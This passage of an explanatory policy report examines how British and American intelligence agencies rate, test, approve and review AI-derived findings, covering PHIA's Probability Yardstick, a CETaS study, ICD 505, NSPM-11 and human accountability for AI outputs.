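The Auditable standard matters most for tracing what a machine did. Analysts should keep a fully referenced version of each product and record any methods or techniques they used, but they "may", and need not, mention those methods in the product itself. An auditor could learn that a model had ranked the incoming reports even if the minister who read the assessment was never told. ICD 203 is stricter, since the product itself should describe its methodologies. Like American endnotes, the British audit file would not directly show a report that a filter had wrongly removed. But if analysts recorded which filter they used, an auditor could run it again and look at what it rejected.

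### The Yardstick and the confidence rating

British analysts express likelihood with the Probability Yardstick, which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) divides into seven ranges.

| Yardstick term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
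| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Unlike the American scale, the Yardstick has gaps between its ranges and no term for an even chance. Some terms also have different meanings in British and American usage. An American analyst can call an event with a 42 percent chance "unlikely," whereas a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility." Copying a likelihood term from an allied assessment into a British one may therefore change the judgment.

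PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would make them look too precise. That reason is weaker for a well-tested classifier, whose error rates are quantitative. But a classifier's figure usually applies to a narrower question than the one in the assessment. For example, a detector may give a 70 percent chance that an image shows a launcher, and the analyst still has to judge whether the brigade has deployed.

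PHIA expresses confidence using the Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR), which is high, moderate or low. Analysts choose the rating with an evaluation tool that covers three categories. Information Base concerns the sources behind the assessment, Analytical Rigour concerns how analysts examined them, and Complexity & Volatility concerns the subject, including how fast it is changing. A written statement accompanies the rating and identifies the specific source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect on the judgment and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence. PHIA's published description gives more detail than ICD 203 on what goes into a rating, but it does not define the boundary between moderate and high.

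### How the study worked

The JIO and GCHQ commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research center at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The study examines how analysts should present AI-enriched intelligence to strategic decision-makers, meaning ministers and senior officials whose contribution materially affects a national security decision. The views in it are the researchers' own.

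The work ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The researchers reviewed the literature, consulted a few outside experts, and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise (a discussion-based simulation) with 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies. In a scenario about election security, the officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier. The researchers had invented the classifier and its outputs but made them technically plausible.

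Hughes and colleagues left four subjects for later research: operational and tactical decisions, AI-enriched intelligence from allies, the use of such intelligence to justify investigations or warrants, and attacks on the AI systems. Because their report was unclassified, they also could not discuss how far the assessment bodies had already adopted AI. The omission of allied material is serious for Britain because it relies heavily on intelligence from its partners, and a British analyst may receive an American report without knowing which AI model contributed to it.

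The evidence is limited. Sixteen people discussed one scenario, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that knowing researchers were watching may have changed the participants' behavior. The study describes no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source. It also gives few counts, attributing most views to participants "generally" or to a minority. The results describe what some senior officials wanted before they would act in January 2024, but do not measure whether those officials could tell a good AI-derived finding from a bad one.

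### What the officials trusted

The officials examined the AI-enriched material much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. A minority asked for technical detail, such as how the model had been trained and evaluated and where else it had been used. Everyone was uncomfortable with models and outputs that nobody could interpret. The group wanted further, interpretable evidence from secret or open sources to support the system's findings.

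They generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. In an election, for example, they might accept a classifier's finding that a cluster of accounts was posting in coordination, but doubt a model's finding that the posts had lowered turnout. They saw AI-enriched intelligence as a good reason to investigate and a guide to where to look, but not as enough on its own for high-stakes action.

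The distinction is sensible, since finding a pattern does not test what produced it. But it could also lead officials to trust event detection too much. The launcher detector described earlier only identifies objects, the kind of task these officials trusted more, and about 85 percent of its flags were wrong. How often a system is right depends on its error rates and how rare its target is, as well as the type of question.

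During the exercise, officials with technical knowledge led the conversation, and those without it were left out of parts of it. One participant admitted to knowing very little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Chilcot had wanted major decisions to follow a real debate among people with different perspectives. If half the group stops contributing when the discussion turns to false-positive rates, the decision is not really collective, and the people who drop out may be those who know most about the country or the politics involved.

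### From many metrics to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose a way to simplify technical information as it moves toward the reader. They call it dimensionality reduction.

1. The analyst starts with technical metrics and sourcing information. The metrics include error rates, precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of real items that the system finds). The sourcing information covers where the training data and the model came from.
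2. All of this becomes two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. The analyst combines the two into one "statistical confidence" rating, which conveys the overall uncertainty of the model's outputs.
4. That rating helps the analyst choose the Yardstick term and write the AnCR statement.

The study's text gives no formula or weights for combining the metrics. It presents the scheme as an extension of current practice, in which analysts condense many doubts about their sources into a likelihood term and a confidence statement. Decision-makers have little time, and few could use a table of precision and recall at six thresholds. A minister who sees only a summary may lose very little if the analyst sees the full metrics.

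The rating removes details that the analyst needs. The launcher detector found 90 of the 100 launchers in 10,000 images and wrongly flagged 495 other images, so about 15 percent of its flags were right. If it searched 10,000 images of a region where 2,000 contain launchers, with the same error rates, it would correctly flag 1,800 and wrongly flag 400, so about 82 percent of its flags would be right. Its overall accuracy would barely change, from 95 to 94 percent, and its consistency would stay the same. A rating based on those two measures would therefore be almost the same for both regions, but the correct Yardstick term for a flagged image, on this evidence alone, is "highly unlikely" in the first region and "highly likely" in the second. Analysts could distinguish the two cases by using precision measured on data that resemble the current target, but the scheme does not specify this.

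One rating per model also hides differences in how reliable its answers are. In the first region, only 10 of the 9,415 images the detector left unflagged contained a launcher. An analyst can rely on the absence of a flag far more than on a flag, partly because launchers are so rare there, yet both findings would carry the same statistical confidence.

Data drift creates a different problem, because historic consistency describes only past performance. If an army repaints its launchers, a detector that has worked well for two years keeps its high rating even if it can no longer detect them. Analysts may not learn what was really at a flagged site for months, if ever, so the rating could stay high long after the detector began to fail. Consistency can also be misleading because a model that makes the same mistake every time is still consistent.

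Provenance is even harder to turn into part of a score. An analyst who learns that a vendor trained a model on images from the open internet should trust its measured error rate less, even though the rate itself stays the same, because the test images may also have been in the training data or an adversary may have planted some of the images. Hughes and colleagues excluded tampering, so they did not examine the case in which provenance matters most.

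The final step of the scheme uses the same rating for both likelihood and confidence, which PHIA treats as different aspects of uncertainty. An analyst worried about a weak model could downgrade a judgment from "likely" to "realistic possibility" and also reduce confidence from moderate to low, counting one weakness twice. The merged rating also combines factors that PHIA's confidence categories separate. Training data fit best under Information Base, test results under Analytical Rigour, and the risk of drift under Complexity & Volatility. The analyst has to name the specific source of doubt in a confidence statement, and would have to go back to the original metrics to find it.

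The single rating therefore seems more useful as a label for readers than as a step in the analysis. An analyst could estimate likelihood from the tested error rates and the rarity of the target, and use provenance and drift to write the confidence statement. The name "statistical confidence" is unfortunate because analysts already have to distinguish analytic confidence from a classifier's confidence score, and it gives "confidence" another meaning.

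### Language models without a usable score

The study also covers large language models, but the exercise used only a classifier, and the scheme assumes the kinds of metrics that classifiers produce. If an analyst asks a language model why a general has resigned, it returns prose with no threshold or error rate. The model internally calculates probabilities for the next word, but a high value may mean only that a phrase is common.

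An analyst could ask the model how sure it is, but the reply, such as "80 percent," is also generated text. Like a classifier's score, it could be used as a probability only if testing had shown it to be calibrated. For a question about a general's resignation, there may be few similar questions with known answers to test it on. Historic consistency is also hard to establish, because a software update, a reworded prompt or a new document in the model's search results can change the answer.

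Narrow tasks are easier to evaluate. If a language model only sorts reports into relevant and irrelevant, testers can measure its errors as they would for any classifier, and the scheme applies, with the faults already described. Testers could also check a sample of summaries and count the claims that the source documents do not support. If 3 percent of claims failed, that figure would help an agency decide whether to use the tool. But a reader of a summary with 40 claims should expect about one to be unsupported, and could not tell from the figure which one it was.

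A rating could even do harm here. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff warns about authoritative-sounding prose and says that analysts may spread an illusion of understanding when they share their work. A respectable-looking rating at the top of such a text would give readers another reason not to check it.

### Is it a breach of standards not to use AI?

Hughes and colleagues base their argument about missed patterns on the Comprehensive standard. They conclude that if AI demonstrably provides insights that other methods cannot, an agency that chooses not to use an available tool breaches that standard.

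The study's interviews give the argument some practical support. Participants said that time pressure already forces analysts to limit their search to the sources that seem most relevant, and several thought they were not making full use of open-source material. One feared that a lack of AI tools could lead to "intelligence failure." The heads of the JIC and GCHQ similarly warned in their foreword that "we risk drowning in data" without AI.

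The wording of the standard gives the argument less support. PHIA asks for "all sources of available and relevant information" and does not mention tools. It is unclear whether a million untranslated messages count as available when nobody has time to translate them. The standard also requires analysts to identify critical information gaps, so a team without a translation tool could arguably comply by telling its readers that it examined only a small part of the material. The Rigorous standard mentions tools but requires only that they be "appropriate to the intelligence requirement." That would support a duty to use AI where it works best and to avoid it elsewhere.

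An AI filter that keeps searching the same material can also make coverage worse, even though an assessment based on its results may look more comprehensive than one based on a human search. The case for using AI is strongest for tasks such as translation and search, where the material would otherwise go unread and a person can check samples of the results. It is weaker for predicting what a particular leader will do. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), a later report by CETaS and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, lists modeling individuals' decisions as a challenge, along with scarce and inconsistent data.

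Hughes and colleagues accept such limits. They advise against using an opaque model where an explainable method could fully answer the question, and conclude that an uninterpretable system should not be the sole basis for a strategic decision. Their advice as a whole amounts to a duty to consider AI and to have a good reason for using it or not.

### Guidance, annexes, training and briefings

Besides a formal accreditation program for AI systems, Hughes and colleagues recommend that PHIA write guidance on when an assessment needs to mention AI, with standard terms for a model's performance and the uncertainty in its outputs. The guidance should add to existing standards without duplicating them, and change as readers become more familiar with AI. Common terms would prevent some simple errors. For example, a rule that every accuracy figure must come with a description of what was measured,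 and on what data, would have caught the mistaken 95 percent figure for the launcher detector.

The 2024 study also recommends that assessments present technical information in layers. The main text should make sense to a reader with no technical background, and an annex on the system's performance and limits should be available on request. This would serve the minority in the exercise who wanted more detail without burdening everyone else. But readers who know least about AI may also be least likely to know that they should ask for the annex, so any limitation that could reverse the judgment belongs in the main text. One interviewee, however, thought that describing a tool at length could lead decision-makers to give it more weight than their other sources.

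The recommendations on training cover both writers and readers. The Intelligence Assessment Academy, which trains British analysts, should find out what they need to learn, and analysts should be able to practice with models in simulated settings. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), Ellison argues that many analysts still lack the understanding to judge what AI tools do. Ellison says they need to be able to ask what question a tool was designed to answer, whether its training data resemble the data at hand, and what its output represents, but they do not need to learn to build the tools. Ellison adds that younger analysts who are comfortable with technology may be less critical of it, so they still need training.

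Hughes and colleagues recommend basic briefings for decision-makers and their staff on AI and on how agencies test it. Some in the profession would see the need for such briefings as a failure. One interviewee said that a report that demands skill from its reader "has gone wrong." Hughes and colleagues reply with the example of Boris Johnson, who as prime minister struggled to understand key statistics and charts during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to evidence at the public inquiry. A minister in the middle of a crisis cannot learn what a false-positive rate is from a report, even one that explains its own findings clearly.

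The most specific proposal is for short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings in which AI-enriched intelligence supports a major decision. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy in the Cabinet Office, would organize them through the government's network of scientific advisers. There is evidence of demand, since the officials in the exercise wanted a briefing beforehand and an expert in the room. But a busy minister could skip the briefing and arrive no better prepared than the participant who felt unable to decide.

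Hughes and colleagues expect decision-makers to want less assurance as they grow more comfortable with AI, and think the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. Comfort is a poor reason to end them, because a minister who has read fifty AI-enriched assessments without incident may have learned little about how often the systems err, especially if nobody checked the assessments afterwards. Evidence from tests or the record of past judgments would be a better reason.

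### What the government has done since

The UK government responded to the study in *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, released with it on April 23, 2024. In that statement, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The statement also referred to the Generative AI Framework for HMG, which gives general guidance to people working in government. Dowden's party lost power less than three months later, and no other official response had been found by early December 2026.

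PHIA has since published or updated several documents, but none contains the recommended guidance. In January 2025 it updated its framework of the skills analysts need. Under that framework, the most expert analysts should use "emerging technologies" to improve their methods and reduce the risks, but the text does not mention AI. In March 2025 PHIA published the current texts of the Common Analytical Standards and the explanation of the Yardstick and confidence ratings. Neither mentions AI, and PHIA lists no update to the explanation of uncertainty since then. PHIA may have issued guidance internally or at a higher classification, but ministers' staff and outside experts cannot comment on terms they have not seen.

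Parliament's oversight reports do not settle the matter. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament recorded in December 2025 that the JIO had reported no major projects for 2023/24, but that year ended before the study came out. The same entry suggests one reason for slow progress. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East put the JIO's analysts under heavy pressure, which the JIO told the committee had affected its internal development work. Meanwhile MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was putting research money into the government's AI Taskforce, partly to speed up AI adoption across the national security community.

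The Ministry of Defence has publicly gone further than PHIA. Its *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires the ministry to follow the law and a set of principles, including human responsibility, understanding and reliability, when it develops and uses AI. Defence Intelligence, one of the larger producers of British assessments, is part of the ministry, so the rules may well cover systems that its analysts use. The rules apply to defense AI in general, and nothing indicates that the ministry wrote them in response to the study.

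*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, argues that British agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences." A companion report of the same name finds that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The group had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries, and its main concern is surveillance rather than the quality of assessments. Hughes and colleagues, who interviewed officials, reported that the intelligence agencies did have detailed policies on using AI, but found no agreed minimum technical standard for the systems across government.

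## Approving and testing an AI system before analysts rely on it

American agencies had common minimum standards for some AI systems from October 2024 until June 2026, when NSPM-11 rescinded the AI Framework that contained them. By testing a tool before analysts rely on it, an agency can learn how often it errs and on what kind of material, but not which particular outputs are wrong.

### Which uses needed extra checks

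The White House framework sorted AI by use rather than technology, so the same model could be banned for one task and face almost no special rules for another. It banned nine kinds of use, and most of these bans protected individuals. For example, agencies could not track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. Only one ban dealt with intelligence products. It barred agencies from sending out analysis based solely on AI without a warning.

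The framework allowed high-impact uses of AI if agencies followed the minimum practices. It presumed that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, including labeling someone a suspected terrorist when the label could affect that person's liberty, handling dangerous biological or nuclear materials, and producing finished intelligence by AI alone. Agencies had to check every other use against the framework's general definition of high impact. A separate category, for AI that affected federal employees, required the same practices and a few more.

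For everything else, probably including most of the AI that analysts use, the framework only encouraged agencies to follow the practices. A system that named suspected terrorists was presumed to be high-impact, but one that predicted whether an army would cross a border was not listed, although a mistaken prediction could contribute to a war. Department heads could add categories and had to publish an unclassified list of their additions.

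### What a high-impact system had to pass

The agency began with an impact assessment, in which it had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, describe how the system might fail, and judge whether the data were good enough. An office that wanted a language model to find reports on missile exports, for example, would have had to compare it with an alternative such as a keyword search. If the agency could not see a commercial model's training data, it had to get an adequate description from the supplier. It was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

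The agency then had to test the system in a realistic context. A system that translates intercepts, for example, would need to be tested on noisy recordings full of slang, not news broadcasts. Someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the system for its planned use, but only "to the extent practicable." The framework suggested the agency's Chief AI Officer as one possible evaluator. That officer's other duties included promoting AI and removing barriers to its use, so an evaluator independent of the developers could still be under pressure to deploy the system.

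Operators needed training on the specific product, including how it was expected to fail. Agencies also had to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Once the system was in use, they had to monitor it, share the results with its operators, and periodically have people review whether circumstances had changed.

Some of this survives elsewhere, assuming ICD 505 remains in force. The last column of the table shows what is missing if clause D.5.b of that directive no longer incorporates the 2024 practices.

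| 2024 practice | Closest current provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | ICD 505 still requires one | The 2024 criteria, including comparison with alternatives |
| Realistic testing | NSPM-11 requires testing and validation; the 2020 ethics framework calls for an accuracy test | An explicit demand for realistic conditions |
| Independent evaluation | ICD 505 requires periodic audits by the agency itself | An evaluator from outside the development team |
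| Operator training | ICD 505 requires AI skills for each role; NSPM-11 orders a common curriculum | Training on the specific product |
| Monitoring | ICD 505 requires tests for performance shifts | A duty to give operators the results |

The loss of independent evaluation is probably the most serious problem. A team that has spent a year building a classifier may, in good faith, test it on material much like what the team used to build it, and get a misleadingly low error rate that nobody else has reason to question.

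The "Assurance" section of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to make their AI reliable and controllable and to use "rigorous security and functionality measures." These include verification, which usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that it does what its users need. The memorandum also ordered a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance by October 3, 2026, but the baseline practices in that strategy are about security, and a system that is secure against intruders can still mistranslate.

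None of these binding rules requires an agency to decide which errors matter most, but ODNI's 2020 ethics framework asks which performance measures suit the task, how false positives and false negatives would affect the mission, and how analysts and readers will learn the system's accuracy. An office that warns of missile attacks may accept 50 false alarms to avoid missing one launcher. An office that uses the same detector to accuse a government of breaking a treaty would want far fewer false alarms, even if it missed some launchers, so a single approved alert threshold would serve one of the offices badly.

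### Waivers

Each waiver under the 2024 framework lasted one year and covered a single system. Before granting one, the Chief AI Officer had to assess the risk in that system's context and find that the waived practice would either obstruct critical operations or increase risks to safety or privacy. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to reconsider it if the system or its circumstances changed significantly, but could renew a waiver any number of times.

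ICD 505 separately requires an agency, unless told otherwise, to report each waiver or renewal within three days to the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer, who passes the report to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer. The directive does not mention a power to overturn the waiver. Reporting can reveal a pattern, such as one agency repeatedly skipping realistic tests, but the system can go into use in the meantime. If the 2024 practices have lapsed and ODNI has not replaced them, an agency that skips a test has no waiver to report.

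The 2024 waivers covered only the minimum practices, not the prohibitions. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the Department of Homeland Security, which has its own intelligence office, now allows its Chief AI Officer to waive any requirement, including the bans on particular uses. Experts have objected to this change.

### Who approves a system, and for what

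ICD 505 leaves approval to each agency, which must have a process for evaluating proposals to use or reuse an AI system and must ensure that the system is appropriate for the "given use case." The agency's Chief AI Officer oversees its AI systems from acquisition to retirement. A council of these officers, chaired by the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer, discusses common risks.

The directive usefully includes reuse, so approval for one task does not automatically cover the next. But it does not define how broad a use case may be. An agency could approve a model for "imagery analysis," which would cover almost anything an imagery analyst does, or for "finding missile launchers in summer images of desert terrain." Narrow approvals like the second require much more paperwork, but they describe tasks on which a tester can measure the model's performance.

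An authority to operate is an official's decision that a system is secure enough to run on a network, and it is separate from approval for a particular use. Agencies are trying to share these decisions. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (March 2026) reported that ODNI had set up a shared authorization repository, which CyberScoop described as a collection of apps that had undergone a cybersecurity review. The War Department wants its components to accept one another's authorizations quickly, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

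It makes sense for agencies to share security reviews, because once one has established that a program does not leak data, another gains little by repeating all the work. But an analyst who sees the program in an official catalog may assume that somebody has also tested its answers. NSPM-11 creates more opportunities for this mistake because it orders agencies to start exchanging models for common missions.

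Section 6603 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 makes it much harder for an agency to argue that ICD 505's exemption for free public tools covers a free model copied onto a classified network. The section concerns applying the intelligence community's AI policies to publicly available models in classified environments, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

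The British proposal separates the two kinds of approval more clearly. Hughes and colleagues recommend a central program to accredit AI systems against minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, with a record of each system's known biases and what developers have done about them. Individual agencies and assessment bodies would decide whether a system suited a specific problem, each using a process that the central program had also accredited. PHIA would help write the requirements, and technical specialists from across government would do the testing.

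This division lets a central team examine a supplier's security once for everyone, while the people who know the target decide whether a test resembles it. But a body as small as the JIO could hardly maintain a large team for local testing, and an overworked office might treat central accreditation as sufficient. No scheme can approve outputs that do not yet exist, although several officials in the study's exercise wanted one to approve "models and their outputs." Believing that a scheme did so could discourage analysts from checking the outputs.

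### Records, audits and later tests

ICD 505 requires agencies to track each system's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. The community's Chief AI Officer must designate a central registry, decide what its entries contain, and make it searchable across the intelligence agencies, with separate registries for some sensitive models. Once the registry exists, agencies must document and register every model. If the NSA found that a translation model dropped negatives, a good registry would let it find and warn the other agencies that used the model.

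A registry entry needs more than a model's name and supplier to help an office decide whether the model suits its task. It would help if it included the information in the model cards that Hughes and colleagues describe, which are standard records of a model's training data, limitations and intended use.

A registry of models also does not show which version produced a given finding. The 2020 ethics framework asks whether auditors and users will be able to tell which version was running at any moment, what data it drew on, and what outputs it produced. ICD 505 makes part of this mandatory by requiring agencies to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Suppose testers discover in June that the version used in March ignored dates in Arabic documents. An agency with version records can find and correct the March assessments that relied on it. Without those records, the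 agency would have to recheck everything or accept that some assessments might be wrong.

Agencies must also audit their AI periodically for performance and compliance, and their staff must be able to review and verify the results. ICD 505 separately requires tests for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at an interval the agency chooses. The ethics framework includes questions about how much decline is acceptable, who must act on it, and whether the person who receives a complaint has the authority to limit or stop the system's use. If an agency sets no limit in advance, it could keep using a tool that analysts like as accuracy falls from 92 to 89 to 85 percent, because each drop seems too small to justify switching it off.

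### A sound system on unfamiliar material

Hughes and colleagues warn that a model built for a specific purpose may perform unexpectedly on new data. An analyst could easily miss this. Suppose the images in the earlier example all showed desert, and an agency approved the launcher detector because it found 90 percent of the launchers in them. An analyst on another desk then runs it on 10,000 winter images of forest, 100 of which contain launchers. Snow and netting hide the launchers' outlines, and the detector finds only 30.

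It still wrongly flags 495 of the other images, for a total of 525 flags, compared with 585 in the desert test. That difference would not alarm anyone. The analyst examines all 525 flagged images and confirms 30 launchers. Using the approved 90 percent detection rate, the analyst estimates that about 33 images contain launchers. The real number is three times as high, and an assessment based on the estimate could report that most of a missile brigade had left.

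The software has not changed, so a routine test for performance shifts could also miss the problem. Rerunning the original desert images would produce the original score. Testers would have to test the detector on images of the forest.

A rough test need not be large. If analysts examined 1,000 randomly chosen forest images themselves, they would expect to find about 10 launchers. If the detector had flagged only three of those 10, they would know that something was wrong, because a system that really found 90 percent would do that badly in fewer than one in 100,000 such tests. A precise estimate would take more work. Even 5,000 images would contain only about 50 launchers, leaving the measured detection rate uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. When targets are rare, local testing requires analysts to examine many images, which is one reason offices are tempted to use someone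 else's results.

ICD 505 would require a new approval here only if the agency treated winter forest as a new use case. NSPM-11 partly addresses the problem, because its definition of robustness includes performance "outside intended operating conditions." But a general robustness test cannot cover every target, and a detector that works well in fog and darkness may still fail in snow. The British idea of assurance for each problem fits this case best, but only if someone recognizes the forest as a new problem.

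For language models, unfamiliar material is harder to recognize. A model that an agency has tested on summarizing foreign newspapers will summarize intercepted chat messages just as fluently, even though the messages may contain jokes, code words and references to earlier conversations that the newspapers lacked. The analyst may think of both jobs as summarizing and not realize that the second is a new use that needs approval.

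### Models that vendors replace every few months

Microsoft needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The War Department now wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and a January strategy memorandum makes this a primary procurement criterion, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Half of the 18 intelligence organizations belong to that department. NSPM-11 gave all the intelligence agencies until October 3 to revise their procurement for "rapid onboarding."

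The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the handling of classified information, wrote in its March 2026 notice *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* that agencies often adopt AI faster than they can develop guidance and risk policies for it. GovCIO Media's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve* describes a defense conference where intelligence and FBI officials discussed buying and testing models that change within weeks or even days.

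If a vendor replaces its model every three months, an annual audit covers only one version in four. A new version will usually be better on average, but it may be worse at the task an analyst needs. For example, it might translate Russian more accurately and Tigrinya less accurately, and the vendor's published score would still rise.

It is also unclear whether ICD 505 treats a new version as a new system. If it does, an agency must approve the same product four times a year. If it does not, an approval from early 2025 could cover a model that has little but its name in common with the original. The directive does require agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade an intelligence function. A War Department agency that aimed to install a model within 30 days of its release would have to send any such notice by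 the release date, before it could do much testing of its own.

Agencies could slow the changes down. NSPM-11 requires them to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause seems mainly meant to keep suppliers from disabling military tools, but an agency could use it to hold a model at a tested version until the next one passes testing. However, NSPM-11 does not define "materially". A frozen model's knowledge also becomes outdated, and analysts who can get a better model at home will resent the frozen one or look for ways around it.

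Retesting whenever the model changes would work better than retesting on fixed dates. For each important use, an office could keep a private set of past material with known answers, such as 500 intercepts that linguists have already translated, and test every new version on it before adopting it. Building the set might take months, but a classifier could run through it in hours. The office could also run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and have analysts examine the cases where the versions disagree, although this would not reveal errors that both make. Testing a system that drafts text takes longer because people have to grade the drafts. Any test set also needs fresh examples as targets change their equipment and language.

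ICD 505 lets agencies choose how often to test, so they may test each new version before it goes into use, but they are not required to. The British recommendation to accredit an organization's testing process may therefore remain useful longer than accreditation of individual systems. A model's certificate can be out of date within three months, but an office that has shown it can test models properly can apply the same method to the next one.

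## Human review of AI-derived findings

Testing can measure how often a tool errs, but a person still has to find the particular outputs that are wrong. Three parts of that role are easy to confuse: being responsible for a finding, having the power to reject it, and actually checking it. Suppose a branch chief approves an assessment that contains a mistranslated intercept. The chief is responsible for including the intercept and could have cut it, but if nobody compared the translation with the recording, the error still reaches the president.

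### What the American texts require

ODNI's 2020 ethics framework makes the amount of human involvement depend on risk. It asks offices at what points, "if any," the decision process requires a person, and whether that person should step in before the results enter analysis or before the outputs are used elsewhere. The words "if any" let an office decide that the process requires no one. ODNI's principles call for human judgment especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. A wrong estimate of a foreign army's plans seldom does that, so this emphasis does not generally cover finished intelligence.

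Under the framework, an office should also consider who is accountable, whether that person knows it, what qualifications the role requires, and how accountability passes to someone else. It should consider what the accountable person needs to know to judge the system's reliability, who should help settle a dispute about an output, and whether adding an accountable person could introduce bias. For example, an analyst who has predicted an invasion may accept the AI-derived findings that support the prediction and scrutinize only those that do not.

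Section D.6 of ICD 505 is binding, assuming the directive survived the June rescission. It says intelligence personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that come from using AI, and must "be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI-derived findings "when appropriate."

ODNI did not specify which personnel are answerable for the AI's part in an assessment. An analyst, an editor and a manager may all handle the same assessment, and each could assume that one of the others is responsible. A separate clause partly addresses this by requiring each agency to have a process for identifying who is accountable for inaccurate outputs, but that process starts only once someone has noticed an error. Agencies must also tell users how to give feedback on a system's performance, so an analyst who spots a bad translation should know where to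 report it.

"Be able to" seems to require more than permission, because an analyst who sees only a model's summary, without the reports behind it, cannot seriously challenge it. "When appropriate" is vaguer. It could mean whenever the analyst doubts a finding, or only when a supervisor agrees. The first reading fits the rest of the section better, because it would be unfair to hold analysts responsible for findings they had no power to reject.

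D.6 does not require anyone to check a particular finding before using it. An analyst who accepted every output unread would still be responsible for the results and able to reject them, and so would arguably comply with both clauses. That analyst would have more trouble complying with ICD 203, which calls for a product to describe the quality and credibility of its sources and methods, because it is hard to describe them honestly without looking at them. The duty to check therefore comes mostly from ICD 203, which does not mention AI.

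NSPM-11 places accountability much higher, on commanders, directors and agency heads. They cannot read every output, but they can hire reviewers, give them time and refuse to deploy a tool that nobody has time to check. Making leaders answerable could encourage them to do so. However, NSPM-11 does not hold them accountable for the accuracy of assessments.

| Text | Who is responsible | Power to reject a finding | Duty to check it |
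|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics framework (advice) | Asks each office to decide | Asks who should help settle disputes | Asks when a person should step in and how the office verified results |
| ICD 505 (binding) | Intelligence personnel | Yes, "when appropriate" | None stated |
| NSPM-11 (binding) | Commanders, directors and agency heads | None stated | None stated for individual findings |
| ICD 203 (binding) | Analysts, for all their work | Not addressed | Indirect, through the description of sources and methods |

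*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a series of decisions that transfers authority and responsibility along with the task. ICD 505 allows analysts to hand over the task but requires them to keep the responsibility. This is reasonable, since an agency cannot discipline a model, but it is fair to analysts only if they have enough time and information to judge the model's work.

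### The CIA's first AI-generated report

SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) found that many managers had banned or severely limited generative AI in analysis, often restricting it to narrow uses such as summarizing documents. On April 9, 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at an SCSP event that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

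Published accounts differ on how much of the work people did. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a repost of a Politico article, called the report "autonomous." Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said it involved no people. SCSP, which hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted" in its summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. These descriptions could all refer to the same event. An officer might have chosen the sources, a system might have written the whole text without help, and another officer might then have approved it.

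It is also unclear whether the report was finished intelligence. According to Legaltech Monitor, it was a milestone for the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs human sources. That directorate mainly sends out raw reports of what its sources have said, while the Directorate of Analysis writes most of the CIA's finished assessments. The 2024 AI Framework, still in force in April, presumed that using AI to write a finished assessment on its own was high-impact, and required human oversight or a waiver for that use. The presumption did not apply to raw reports.

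An error in a raw report could be harder to catch because analysts treat such reports as evidence and cite them in endnotes. If the AI changed "the minister might resign" to "the minister will resign," an analyst would have little reason to suspect that the error came from the AI and not the source. Checking the endnotes would not reveal the error, because the assessment would match the report.

The CIA has not said publicly what the report was about, which model wrote it, or what material the model used. It also has not said how anyone reviewed the report, including whether a person compared each claim with its source, how long this took, what the reviewers changed, or whether they rejected earlier versions. The agency may have good reasons to keep the subject secret, but it could disclose how many errors reviewers found without revealing it.

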